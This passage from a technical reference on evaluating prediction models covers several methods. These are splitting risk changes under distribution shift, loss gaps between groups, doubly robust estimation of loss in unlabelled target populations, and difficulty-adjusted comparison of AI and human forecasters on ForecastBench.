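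This is still the best way to decide which model is better for a given population. Raw loss is more useful for finding where errors do the most harm, and a skill score is more useful for checking whether a model beats a trivial one.

### Splitting a difference in risk

Often the model stays the same and only the population changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) mentions a sepsis detection model, used in hundreds of US hospitals, that performed substantially worse in practice than its vendor had claimed. The remedy for such a drop depends on whether the new population contains more hard cases or whether similar cases now have different outcomes.

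Let P be the source population and Q the target population. Write ℓ_P(x) for the model's average loss among source cases with inputs x, and ℓ_Q(x) for its average loss among target cases with the same inputs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard split of the difference in risk:

R(g; Q) − R(g; P) = (E_Q[ℓ_P(X)] − E_P[ℓ_P(X)]) + E_Q[ℓ_Q(X) − ℓ_P(X)].

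The term in large brackets is the effect of case mix, which is the difference in inputs between the two populations, with the loss for each type of case kept as it was in the source. The last term is the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Suppose a model moves from a clinic to a hospital:

| Type of case | Share in clinic | Share in hospital | Average loss in clinic | Average loss in hospital |
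|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 5 | 6 |
| All cases | | | 1.4 | 3.3 |

With the hospital's case mix but the clinic's losses, the average loss would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Case mix therefore accounts for 1.2 of the increase of 1.9, and the changed relation for 0.7. Changing the losses first and the case mix second attributes 1.35 to case mix and 0.55 to the changed relation. Both calculations are correct, so the share attributed to case mix, 63% in the first calculation, depends partly on the order of the steps.

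A bigger difficulty arises if the hospital treats children and the clinic never did. There is then no clinic loss to use for children, and the split is undefined. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing outcomes only on a "shared" case mix, which gives the most weight to cases that are common in both populations. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of a type of case in the source and the target, its shared weight is proportional to

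p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

For the clinic and hospital, the shared mix is about 82% ordinary and 18% hard. The difference in risk then has three parts:

| Case mix | Losses | Average loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Clinic | 1.40 | |
| Shared | Clinic | 1.73 | +0.33 |
| Shared | Hospital | 2.32 | +0.59 |
| Hospital | Hospital | 3.30 | +0.98 |

The middle change, 0.59, is the effect of the changed relation, and the other two are effects of case mix. The change from the clinic's mix to the shared mix is large when the target has more of the hard cases already seen in the source. The change from the shared mix to the hospital's is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the source. Cai and colleagues estimate the two averages for the shared mix by weighting the recorded cases. They report that their conclusions depended little on the exact definition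 of "shared".

They tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created the differences between populations themselves, so they knew what result the method should give.

| Training data | Main cause found | Remedy | Accuracy on target before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education (target: Maryland) | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61% | 70% |
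| Only people aged 25 or under (target: all ages) | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under (target: all ages) | Case mix, with more of it from familiar cases | Give older people more weight in training | 69% | 80% |

In the Maryland example, whether the relation between inputs and employment differs between the states depends on which inputs the analyst has. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. If education is not an input, a person in Maryland and a person in West Virginia who look identical in the data have different chances of having a job. Including education turns part of the changed relation into a difference in case mix, which the model can take into account.

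A model can also reduce the difference in inputs between populations without improving its predictions. Cai and colleagues studied a method that trains a neural network to represent satellite images so that those from different periods and regions are hard to tell apart. The method reduced the loss due to differences in the represented inputs, but the loss due to a changed relation between those inputs and the outcome grew. The model did no better on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

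Neither part of the split measures the quality of the model, because both can include irreducible loss. In the earlier barometer example, the chance of rain was 80% when the barometer was falling and 20% when it was rising. A model that predicts exactly those chances is perfect where it was built. The table shows what happens if it moves to places where the barometer falls on half of all days too, but the true chances differ:

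| True chances of rain | Irreducible loss | Excess risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0225 | 0.07 |

Suppose a model predicts chances of 80% and 20%, and these are correct in the original population. In a new population where the true chances are 70% and 30%, its Brier score rises by 0.06, but a better model could lower it by only 0.01. Where the true chances are 95% and 5%, the score falls by more than half, although every prediction is now wrong by 15 percentage points. A model can therefore have a lower loss in a new population and still need recalibrating.

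An average can also hide a large change for a few people. Singh and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The drop could mean that accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for a tenth of the patients and stayed the same for everyone else. Their method tests whether loss has risen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, with separate tests for changes in case mix and for a changed relation. If it finds such a subgroup, it searches for the few inputs that could explain the rise. An expert has to decide in advance how large a subgroup and how large a rise would matter.

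### Loss gaps between groups of people

The populations may also be groups that one model serves, such as men and women. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied the split into irreducible loss, squared bias and variance to each group separately. They call the irreducible part noise. Averaged over possible training sets, the gap in squared error between groups A and B is

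(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias²_A − bias²_B) + (variance_A − variance_B).

The way to reduce a gap in loss between groups depends on its source. If the inputs predict outcomes less well in one group, the developer needs to measure additional inputs. If the model is too simple to fit both groups, a more flexible model may help. If one group has too little training data, collecting more can reduce the variance of predictions for that group.

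Chen and colleagues also proved that if the noise differs between groups, even the best possible model has unequal losses. The only way to equalize them without new information is to make predictions worse for at least one group. Many methods for fair prediction at the time constrained the model, but Chen and colleagues argued that developers should first find out whether better data would reduce the gap.

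Their study of income shows that a gap in the Brier score may reveal little about how well a model works for different groups. They trained a random forest on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its Brier score was better (lower) for women, at 0.06, than for men, at 0.13, but high incomes were also less common among women. Outside executive and managerial jobs, 26% of men and 9% of women earned more than $50,000, and at those rates a null model would score about 0.19 for men and 0.08 for women.

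At a cutoff of 50%, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, a difference within the margin of error. Among high-earning executives and managers, it missed 41% of women and 16% of men, a much larger difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available inputs may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might reduce the gap.

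Adding data also narrowed the gap between the two miss rates, which shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Projections suggested that the gap would remain even with unlimited data. In a separate study of book reviews, the MSE of predicted ratings was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. By the study's estimate, more reviews of women's books might close this gap completely.

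The formula makes these diagnoses look more certain than they are. Analysts can estimate the variance by refitting the model on resampled data, but separating noise from bias is difficult when there are many inputs. Projecting from a learning curve also requires assuming that the curve will keep its shape beyond the available data.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that the same measurement error can affect groups differently. Suppose an employer wants to predict ability from a test. Ability averages 0 in a group that makes up 80% of applicants and 4 in a group that makes up the other 20%, with a variance of 1 in each. The test adds random error with a variance of 1 to every score. A least-squares line fitted to all applicants pulls predictions towards the overall average of 0.8, because part of any high or low score is likely to be error. On average, it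 overestimates ability by 0.18 in the larger group and underestimates it by 0.70 in the smaller one. The MSE is 0.69 for the larger group and 1.15 for the smaller. If the model also used group membership, the MSE would be 0.5 for both, so the whole gap is excess risk. Whether an employer may use group membership this way is a legal and ethical question.

Later work has tried to separate such gaps from differences in case mix. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, weight the whole population so that its inputs match those of one group, then compare the weighted loss with that group's loss. If the two are equal, the group's inputs explain why its loss differs from the average. Among racial and ethnic groups in US census data, inputs explained more of the differences in loss for predicting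 income than for predicting enrollment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding group membership as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that this method doesn't show whether a loss is high because the model is poor or because the problem is hard. Suppose a model predicts badly for old people of every ethnicity, and one ethnic group has more old people. Weighting by age removes the gap in loss between the ethnic groups, which suggests that the model treats them alike. Yet a model that predicted better for old people would help that group most. One can check for this by training a better model, if one exists, and comparing the two models' losses within each group.

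Some researchers instead judge a model by its loss in the group where that loss is highest. This follows the principle that users suffer the whole loss, and it prevents good results for a large group from hiding bad results for a small one. But the group with the highest loss may have the least predictable outcomes. A developer could then focus on reducing a loss that is almost entirely irreducible and give less attention to a group with a lower loss but more excess risk.

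Average losses in small groups can differ by chance. If the individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 25 people has a standard error of 0.04, which is larger than many real gaps. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression across all the groups instead of analyzing each one separately. It reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and its tests can identify cases where harmless factors explain the variation.

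All of these methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, the records will show too few cases, and a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will have a low loss for that group. Pfohl and colleagues stress that nobody can detect such errors from the recorded data without knowing how the bias arose.

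## Estimating loss in a population whose outcomes were not recorded

A hospital considering a prediction model knows its patients' ages, diagnoses and test results, but not yet their outcomes. The model's developer has both these inputs and the outcomes, but for patients elsewhere. A model's loss can differ greatly between populations, so the loss the developer measured may be a poor estimate of the loss at the hospital. The hospital can sometimes estimate the loss for its own patients by combining their inputs with the developer's records.

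Model 2 from the previous section has a squared error of 1 on ordinary cases and 64 on hard ones. Hard cases make up 5% of the source population, where the developer recorded outcomes, and 20% of the target population, where the hospital would use the model. The source MSE is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 64 = 4.15. If the squared error for each type of case is the same in the target, the MSE there is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 64 = 13.6, as before. This calculation requires the share of hard cases in the target but none of the target's outcomes.

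### When source outcomes are enough

As before, let P be the source and Q the target. The hospital wants the target risk, R(g; Q) = E_Q[L(Y, g(X))]. Morrison and colleagues rely on two conditions under which source outcomes and target inputs determine this number:

- Same outcome relation: among cases with the same inputs, outcomes have the same distribution in both populations.
- Overlap: every combination of inputs that occurs in the target can also occur in the source.

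Statisticians call a difference in case mix with an unchanged outcome relation "covariate shift", covariates being another name for inputs. With the average losses ℓ_P(x) and ℓ_Q(x) and the shares p(x) and q(x) from the previous section, write w(x) for the ratio q(x)/p(x). Then

R(g; Q) = E_Q[ℓ_Q(X)] = E_Q[ℓ_P(X)] = E_P[w(X) L(Y, g(X))].

The first step averages the loss within each type of case and then over types. The second replaces target losses with source losses, which is valid because the outcome relation is the same in both populations. The last step uses q(x) = w(x)p(x) and requires overlap, since without it w(x) would involve dividing by zero.

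The model g need not be correct. X can include variables that g does not use, so an analyst evaluating a model that uses only age can still adjust for smoking.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) point out in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* that equal average outcomes at each value of the inputs are not enough to estimate loss in the target population from source outcomes. Suppose outcomes average 10 in both populations but have a variance of 1 in the source and 4 in the target. A model that predicts 10 has an MSE of 1 in the source and 4 in the target. This problem cannot arise with yes-or-no outcomes, because their mean determines their whole distribution.

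### Prediction error modifiers

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a "prediction error modifier" if the model's expected loss varies with it. If such a variable has a different distribution in the target population, the loss measured in the source population will usually be a misleading estimate of the loss in the target. Whether a case is ordinary or hard is a prediction error modifier for the model above, but not for a model that is wrong by 2 on every case.

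A variable can be an error modifier under one loss but not another. Suppose a model's absolute error is 2 for all men, while it is 0 for three-quarters of women and 4 for the rest. The MSE is 4 for both sexes, but the MAE is 2 for men and 1 for women. If the target population has a higher proportion of women than the source population, the source MSE still equals the target MSE, but the source MAE is too high.

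A variable that strongly affects the outcome does not necessarily affect the loss. Blood pressure rises with age, but a model that accounts for age correctly may predict equally well for younger and older people. The analyst therefore has to identify error modifiers by examining how the losses vary, rather than by listing good predictors of the outcome.

Error modifiers also matter when choosing a model. Cross-validation on source data tends to select the settings that work best for the source's case mix, so Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend weighting the losses during cross-validation too.

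### Three estimators

Suppose the analyst has n_P source cases that were not used to fit the model, and the inputs of n_Q target cases. Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately is difficult when there are many inputs. It is easier to pool the two samples and fit a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict which sample a case came from. Let s(x) be the probability that a pooled case with inputs x came from the source. The odds (1 − s(x))/s(x) equal w(x) times the constant n_Q/n_P, so they can serve as weights.

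The weighting estimator, which earlier researchers had proposed, counts each source loss according to how common such cases are in the target:

(1/n_Q) Σ_source [(1 − ŝ(xᵢ))/ŝ(xᵢ)] Lᵢ.

In the example, the weight w is 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 for ordinary cases and 0.20/0.05 = 4 for hard ones. The weighted average loss is 0.95 × 0.842 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 × 64 = 13.6.

Morrison and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The conditional-loss estimator uses the source data to fit a second model, ĥ(x), which predicts the loss of the first from the inputs. It then averages those predicted losses over the target cases:

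(1/n_Q) Σ_target ĥ(xⱼ).

The doubly robust estimator starts from the same average and corrects it with the weighted errors of ĥ on the source cases:

(1/n_Q) { Σ_target ĥ(xⱼ) + Σ_source [(1 − ŝ(xᵢ))/ŝ(xᵢ)] (Lᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ)) }.

Suppose the analyst gives hard cases a weight of 2 instead of 4, or predicts a loss of 40 for them instead of 64, and gets everything about ordinary cases right. With plenty of data, the estimates of the target MSE would be:

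| Mistake | Weighting | Conditional loss | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Wrong weight | 7.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Wrong predicted loss | 13.6 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Both | 7.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 |

If ĥ is right, the errors Lᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ) average zero at every value of the inputs, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the correction restores exactly what ĥ leaves out, here 0.05 × 4 × (64 − 40) = 4.8. In general, writing ŵ for the estimated weight, the doubly robust estimator misses the target risk by

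E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) (ℓ_P(X) − ĥ(X))].

This is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. When both are wrong in the example, it is 0.05 × (2 − 4) × (64 − 40) = −2.4.

Because the two components' errors multiply, the analyst can also use machine learning for both. Flexible methods avoid assuming a particular formula, but their errors usually shrink more slowly than those of a correct simple model. They might shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), while the standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01. An error of 0.1 in the weights can cause a similar error in the weighting estimate, much larger than its standard error, but the product of two errors of 0.1 is only 0.01. If both errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), their product eventually becomes negligible relative to the standard error, and the usual confidence intervals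 are valid.

Very flexible components also need to be fitted on different cases from those used to calculate the estimate. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) extends the product argument to finite samples for the related task of fitting a model to suit the target population.

### The simulation and the lung cancer study

Morrison and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated yes-or-no outcomes, using the Brier score. In the "wrong" versions below, the component models left out the squares of the inputs, although the true probabilities depended on them.

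| Estimator | Average error relative to the true target risk |
|---|---|
| Source loss, no adjustment | −12% |
| Weighting, right / wrong | +0.07% / −2.9% |
| Conditional loss, right / wrong | +0.08% / −9.4% |
| Doubly robust, both components right | +0.01% |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | +0.05% |
| Doubly robust, only the predicted loss wrong | −0.15% |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −6.4% |
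| Doubly robust, flexible components | −1.1% |

The flexible version used generalized additive models, which fit a smooth curve for each input. It removed most of the bias without anyone having to specify the right formula. However, the doubly robust estimate was further off than the estimate from weighting alone with wrong weights when both of its components were wrong.

In the application, a model predicts whether a smoker or former smoker will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The source data came from 25,825 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, and the model was fitted to half of them. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry criteria. A national health survey included 189 such people but did not follow them to see who developed cancer.

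The trial's participants differed considerably from the eligible population. Only 6% of participants had not finished high school, compared with 36% of the eligible population. Similarly, 48% were current smokers, compared with 62%, and 4% had previously had cancer, compared with 22%. Morrison and colleagues also adjusted for the survey's design, in which some respondents represent more people than others.

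| Estimator | Brier score in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Conditional loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the unadjusted score from the trial. The model would therefore probably have a higher loss in the eligible population than in the trial, although part of the increase may be irreducible, since a population with more current smokers is likely to have more lung cancer. The doubly robust estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.036 to 0.062. The three estimates agree, but this is only mildly reassuring because they use the same data and depend on the same two conditions.

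To compare the estimators with a known answer, Morrison and colleagues split the trial itself into an artificial source and target 1,000 times. The outcome was now a positive first scan, which they knew for everyone. The target Brier score was 0.179. The unadjusted source score was too high by 0.019 on average, while the other three estimators were off by less than 0.002. The split depended only on measured variables, so the relation between those variables and the outcome was the same in source and target by design. The exercise therefore tests whether the estimators work when this condition holds, but not whether it holds between real populations.

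The correction also made the estimates more variable, with standard deviations of 0.023 for weighting and 0.021 for the doubly robust estimator, compared with 0.002 for the unadjusted score. By these figures, a single adjusted estimate would typically miss the true value by slightly more than the unadjusted score did. The conditional-loss estimator has the smallest standard deviation of the three in the text but the largest in the table, so one of these must be a misprint. An unbiased estimate with a wide interval is still less misleading than a biased one with a narrow interval, but it may be too imprecise to support a conclusion.

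### Differences that nobody measured

Without target outcomes, no test can show that the outcome relation is the same in both populations. In the earlier census example, the relation differed between West Virginia and Maryland when the data left out education, and weighting cannot remove such a difference. In the earlier example of a model moved from a clinic to a hospital, weighting the clinic's cases would have missed the 0.7 of extra loss that came from the changed relation.

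An analyst can ask instead how large a change would alter the conclusion. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, suppose that the odds of the event at any given inputs are e^η times as high in the target as in the source. If m(x) is the source probability, the target probability is

e^η m(x) / (1 − m(x) + e^η m(x)).

Setting η = 0 assumes that the relation is unchanged. If the source probability is 20% and the odds double, the target probability is 33%. A prediction of 20% then has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 instead of 0.16. The analyst estimates the target risk for a range of values of η.

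We cannot determine η from the data, but outside knowledge can narrow it down. If a registry reports how common the event is in the target population, we can solve for the η that reproduces that rate. This still assumes that the odds change by the same factor for everyone, which a single overall rate cannot confirm.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh applied the method to patients with heart disease who had surgery. The source was 430 patients who had declined to join a randomized trial, and the target was 337 who had joined. The outcome was death within ten years, which occurred in 18.6% of the source patients. They let the target's death rate vary from half to double that figure, which gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25 and estimated Brier scores from 0.11 to 0.27.

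That is a very wide range for two groups from the same study. Much of it comes from varying the assumed death rate, because a null model's score would also rise from 0.08 to 0.23 across the assumed rates. Knowing the target population's death rate more precisely would therefore make the estimate much more useful.

The sensitivity analysis also offers less protection against mistakes. In the standard version for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate relies on a correct model of the source probabilities, even when the weights are correct.

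Some evidence suggests that measured differences between populations can indicate the size of unmeasured ones. *Beyond reweighting* compared sites in two large projects that repeated the same studies in many places. With suitably standardized measures, the shift in inputs between two sites could bound the shift in the relation between inputs and outcome. If this holds more widely, it could help analysts choose a range for η. However, those projects compared the results of experiments, not the losses of prediction models.

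### Too little overlap

Two populations can satisfy the overlap condition even when cases that are common in the target are rare in the source. If hard cases made up only 0.5% of the source in the first example, each would need a weight of 40. A sample of 1,000 source cases would contain about five of them, and those five would account for 94% of the estimated target MSE. If one of the five had a squared error of 144 instead of 64, the estimate would rise by 3.2.

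One remedy is to shrink the weights. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1 and average models fitted with different powers. A power of 0 ignores the shift, and a power of 1 corrects for it fully. Shrinking the weights can improve a fitted model, since a large gain in stability may outweigh a little bias. It is less attractive for estimating risk. For example, taking the square roots of the weights 0.842 and 4, and rescaling them to average 1, gives an estimated MSE of about 7.5 when the true value is 13.6.

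*Kernel mean matching enhances risk estimation under spatial distribution shifts* applies kernel mean matching to models that predict across a map. This method chooses weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs, without first estimating how common each location is in either sample.

No choice of weights helps if a type of case cannot occur in the source. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives two examples. If a hospital never treats tumors of the middle throat, and tumor location is an input, a model built there cannot make predictions for patients with these tumors. If the source includes only adults, a model can make a prediction for a 16-year-old, but its accuracy depends on whether the formula for adults also holds for teenagers. A conditional-loss model can extrapolate in the same way, and its output does not show when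 it has done so.

The analyst then has to defend the extrapolation or restrict the target. For treatment effects, *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes chance gaps in a sample, which call for extrapolation that may be sensitive to the choice of model, from structural gaps, which require further assumptions or a narrower population. The data can support an estimate of the expected loss among adults, although the hospital may have wanted an estimate for a broader population.

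If outcomes are available for an outside group of patients, the analyst can measure performance in subgroups rather than report a single average. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes grouping the patients by their similarity to those used to develop the model. This makes it easier to tell whether the model performs poorly in general or only on patients unlike those used to develop it.

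### Missing outcomes in the source

Often the source outcomes are incomplete too. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns a blood test result only if a doctor orders the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this problem with covariate shift. If r(x) is the probability that the source records an outcome for a case with inputs x, each recorded loss gets the weight

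w(x) / r(x).

A hard case with w = 4 and a 50% chance of having its outcome recorded therefore gets a weight of 8. The method requires that, among patients with the same inputs, those with recorded outcomes are typical of the rest. This condition fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell and the data don't include what the doctor noticed. Ulichney and Coston add a loss model and a correction, as in the doubly robust estimator.

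They tested the method on records from a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its MAE at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes and the gaps in recording, so they knew the true MAE. Morrison and colleagues' estimator, which corrects only for covariate shift, overestimated the MAE at all three hospitals, and its bias grew as recording depended more on patients' characteristics. The combined method had the least bias.

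Its advantage in total error was less consistent. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method had the lowest total error.

In a further experiment with real laboratory results, the methods sometimes gave clearly different estimates. For low blood oxygen at one hospital, for instance, the unadjusted source loss was well below the combined estimate. The choice of method therefore matters, but the experiment cannot show which estimate was right because nobody knows the outcomes of patients who never had the test.

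The most informative simulations by Ulichney and Coston broke one assumption at a time. The combined method remained reliable, or at least had the lowest bias, when outcomes were rarely recorded for some types of patient or when the source and target became less alike. Both problems make the weights awkward, which a better estimator can handle. Every method became increasingly biased when an unmeasured variable affected both recording and outcomes, or when the outcome relation changed, because the data did not contain the information needed to correct for these problems.

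### Treatment that changes the outcome

Medical treatment is a common reason that the relation between predictors and outcome differs between populations. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for certain patients who receive no preventive drug in the source population. The target hospital gives such patients a drug that halves the risk to 15%. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.15, even though the predicted risk is now twice the actual risk. Weighting the source losses by age and test results would still give an estimate of 0.21.

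Using the model can itself cause such a change. If doctors treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, some of the predicted heart attacks will not happen, and accurate warnings will look like false alarms. The analyst therefore has to state which treatments are assumed before estimating a target risk. The estimate can be of the loss under the target population's current practice or the loss if nobody received the drug. Estimating the loss without the drug requires data on who received treatment and why, plus assumptions about what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

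The difference between predictions and outcomes can itself be the quantity of interest. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* considers a model built before a hospital introduced proton therapy for cancer. If the model would still be right for untreated patients, the difference between its predictions and the outcomes of treated patients measures the effect of the therapy, although an evaluator who overlooked the therapy would interpret it as poor calibration.

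### Other assumptions about what stays the same

Sometimes the outcome more plausibly determines the inputs than the reverse. For example, a disease may produce the same symptoms everywhere but be more common in one region. Statisticians call this label shift, and estimating the loss then requires weights that depend on the outcome instead of the inputs.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.30 for people with a disease and 0.05 for people without it. If 10% of the source population has the disease, the source loss is 0.075. The model flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it, and it flags 31% of the target population. If label shift holds, the target prevalence π satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31, so π is 30% and the target loss is 0.125. Assuming covariate shift instead could give a different estimate from the same records.

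Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2024), in *Efficient and multiply robust risk estimation under general forms of dataset shift*, developed estimators for several assumptions about what the populations share. Their simulations support the idea that a plausible assumption of this kind makes the estimate more precise.

Other methods rely on the model's own probabilities. If these are calibrated in the target population, a prediction of p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which the analyst can average over the target cases without knowing their outcomes. But this uses the model's probabilities to judge the model, so a model that wrongly predicts 1% for everyone would have an estimated loss of 0.0099 however common the event was. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of estimating the performance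 of yes-or-no classifiers under covariate shift, for use after deployment when outcomes are late or missing. Like the other methods for covariate shift, it cannot be expected to detect a change in how the outcome depends on the predictors.

Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by recording outcomes for some of the target population. For an event that happens to about one person in 20, individual Brier losses typically have a standard deviation of about 0.2. A random sample of roughly 900 people from the target population would therefore match the standard error of 0.0067 in the lung cancer study, without assuming that the outcome relation is the same in the trial and the eligible population. However, researchers would have to follow those people for six years.

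## Comparing AI and human forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasting tournaments eventually record every outcome, so anyone can calculate a forecaster's loss directly instead of estimating it from inputs alone. But an AI system released this year and a person who forecast two years ago have usually answered different questions, and two sets of questions can differ as much as the patients of two hospitals.

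The topic of the questions can affect a Brier score more than the choice of forecaster does. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. On the most recent questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.126 for weather and 0.195 for sports. The Claude models they compared on the same questions differed by at most 0.009. These models date from 2025 and could not search the web, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. A newer model tested only on sports could still look worse than an older one tested only on weather.

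### Coin flips and rare events

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 100 questions. Half concern events with a 50% chance, and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these long-run frequencies, or base rates, has an average Brier score of 0.149. Two others improve on this in different ways:

| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare-event questions | All questions |
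|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the base rate everywhere | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event, base rate elsewhere | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Improves on the coin flips, base rate elsewhere | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Perfect foresight about the rare events can lower the loss on those questions by at most 0.0475, which was the entire loss. A partial improvement on the coin flips lowers the loss by 0.10, so the forecaster with no insight into rare events ranks first by reduction in loss.

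The improvement on the coin flips is large. To achieve it, a calibrated forecaster would need to sort those events into two halves, one with a chance of about 82% and the other with a chance of about 18%. Paleka and colleagues also write that no skill with very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. Telling those apart lowers the Brier score by only 0.01, so the claim is true only of events with a probability below about 1%.

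The log score would almost remove the gap in this example. The forecaster who foresees the rare events would average 0.347, and the one who sorts the coin flips into 82% and 18% would average 0.338.

If one forecaster had answered only the questions about rare events and another only the questions with roughly even odds, the first would have scored far better just by giving the base rate than the second would have with real skill.

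### ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty

This problem affects ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI developers have submitted forecasts on new sets since then. Half the questions in each set come from prediction markets and similar websites, where the price or the crowd's average serves as a probability. The institute generates the other half from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics.

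To compare forecasters across sets, the institute estimates the difficulty of each question, subtracts it from the forecaster's squared error, and adds back the mean difficulty of all questions. Suppose that mean is 0.125:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Difficulty of the questions answered | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.135 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 − 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.095 |

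Forecaster A has the better raw score but did slightly worse than expected given the difficulty of the questions, while B did better than expected. Adding back the mean returns the scores to a familiar scale without changing the ranking.

In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus (2026) explains that the difficulty of a market question on the main leaderboard is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The adjusted score is therefore the forecaster's loss minus the market's loss on the same questions, plus a constant. It compares two forecasters who never answered the same question by measuring each against the market.

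This is fair if a harder question adds the same amount to everyone's expected loss. In symbols, the expected loss of forecaster i on question j has to be

aᵢ + dⱼ,

where aᵢ depends only on the forecaster and dⱼ only on the question. Subtracting dⱼ then leaves aᵢ, whichever questions the forecaster answered. The market must also be an equally good yardstick in both periods. If prices were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, given what anyone could have known at the time, the AI systems would face a tougher comparison than the superforecasters did.

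The condition cannot hold exactly for the Brier score. If we use the base-rate forecaster's loss in the earlier example to measure difficulty, the mean difficulty is 0.149. A forecaster with perfect foresight who answers only the rare-event questions then gets an adjusted score of 0 − 0.0475 + 0.149 = 0.101. If the same forecaster answers only the coin-flip questions, the score is 0 − 0.25 + 0.149 = −0.101. The scores differ even though the forecaster is perfect both times, because hard questions leave more room to beat the reference.

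Dominus found the same pattern in the real data. When the market's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the market does badly. This has little effect on the comparison for superforecasters, because the pattern was weaker among forecasters about as good as the market or better, and the superforecasters' questions were not unusually favorable. Correcting for their mix of questions would change their loss relative to the market from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction is coarse, since it sorts questions only by how close the price was to 50%, but it would take a much larger error to change the superforecasters' ranking against the market.

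The institute also tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose ranking it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown these scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

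100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A higher index is better, unlike the losses in the rest of this reference. Perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. When the index was introduced, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 converted to 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converted to 67.9.

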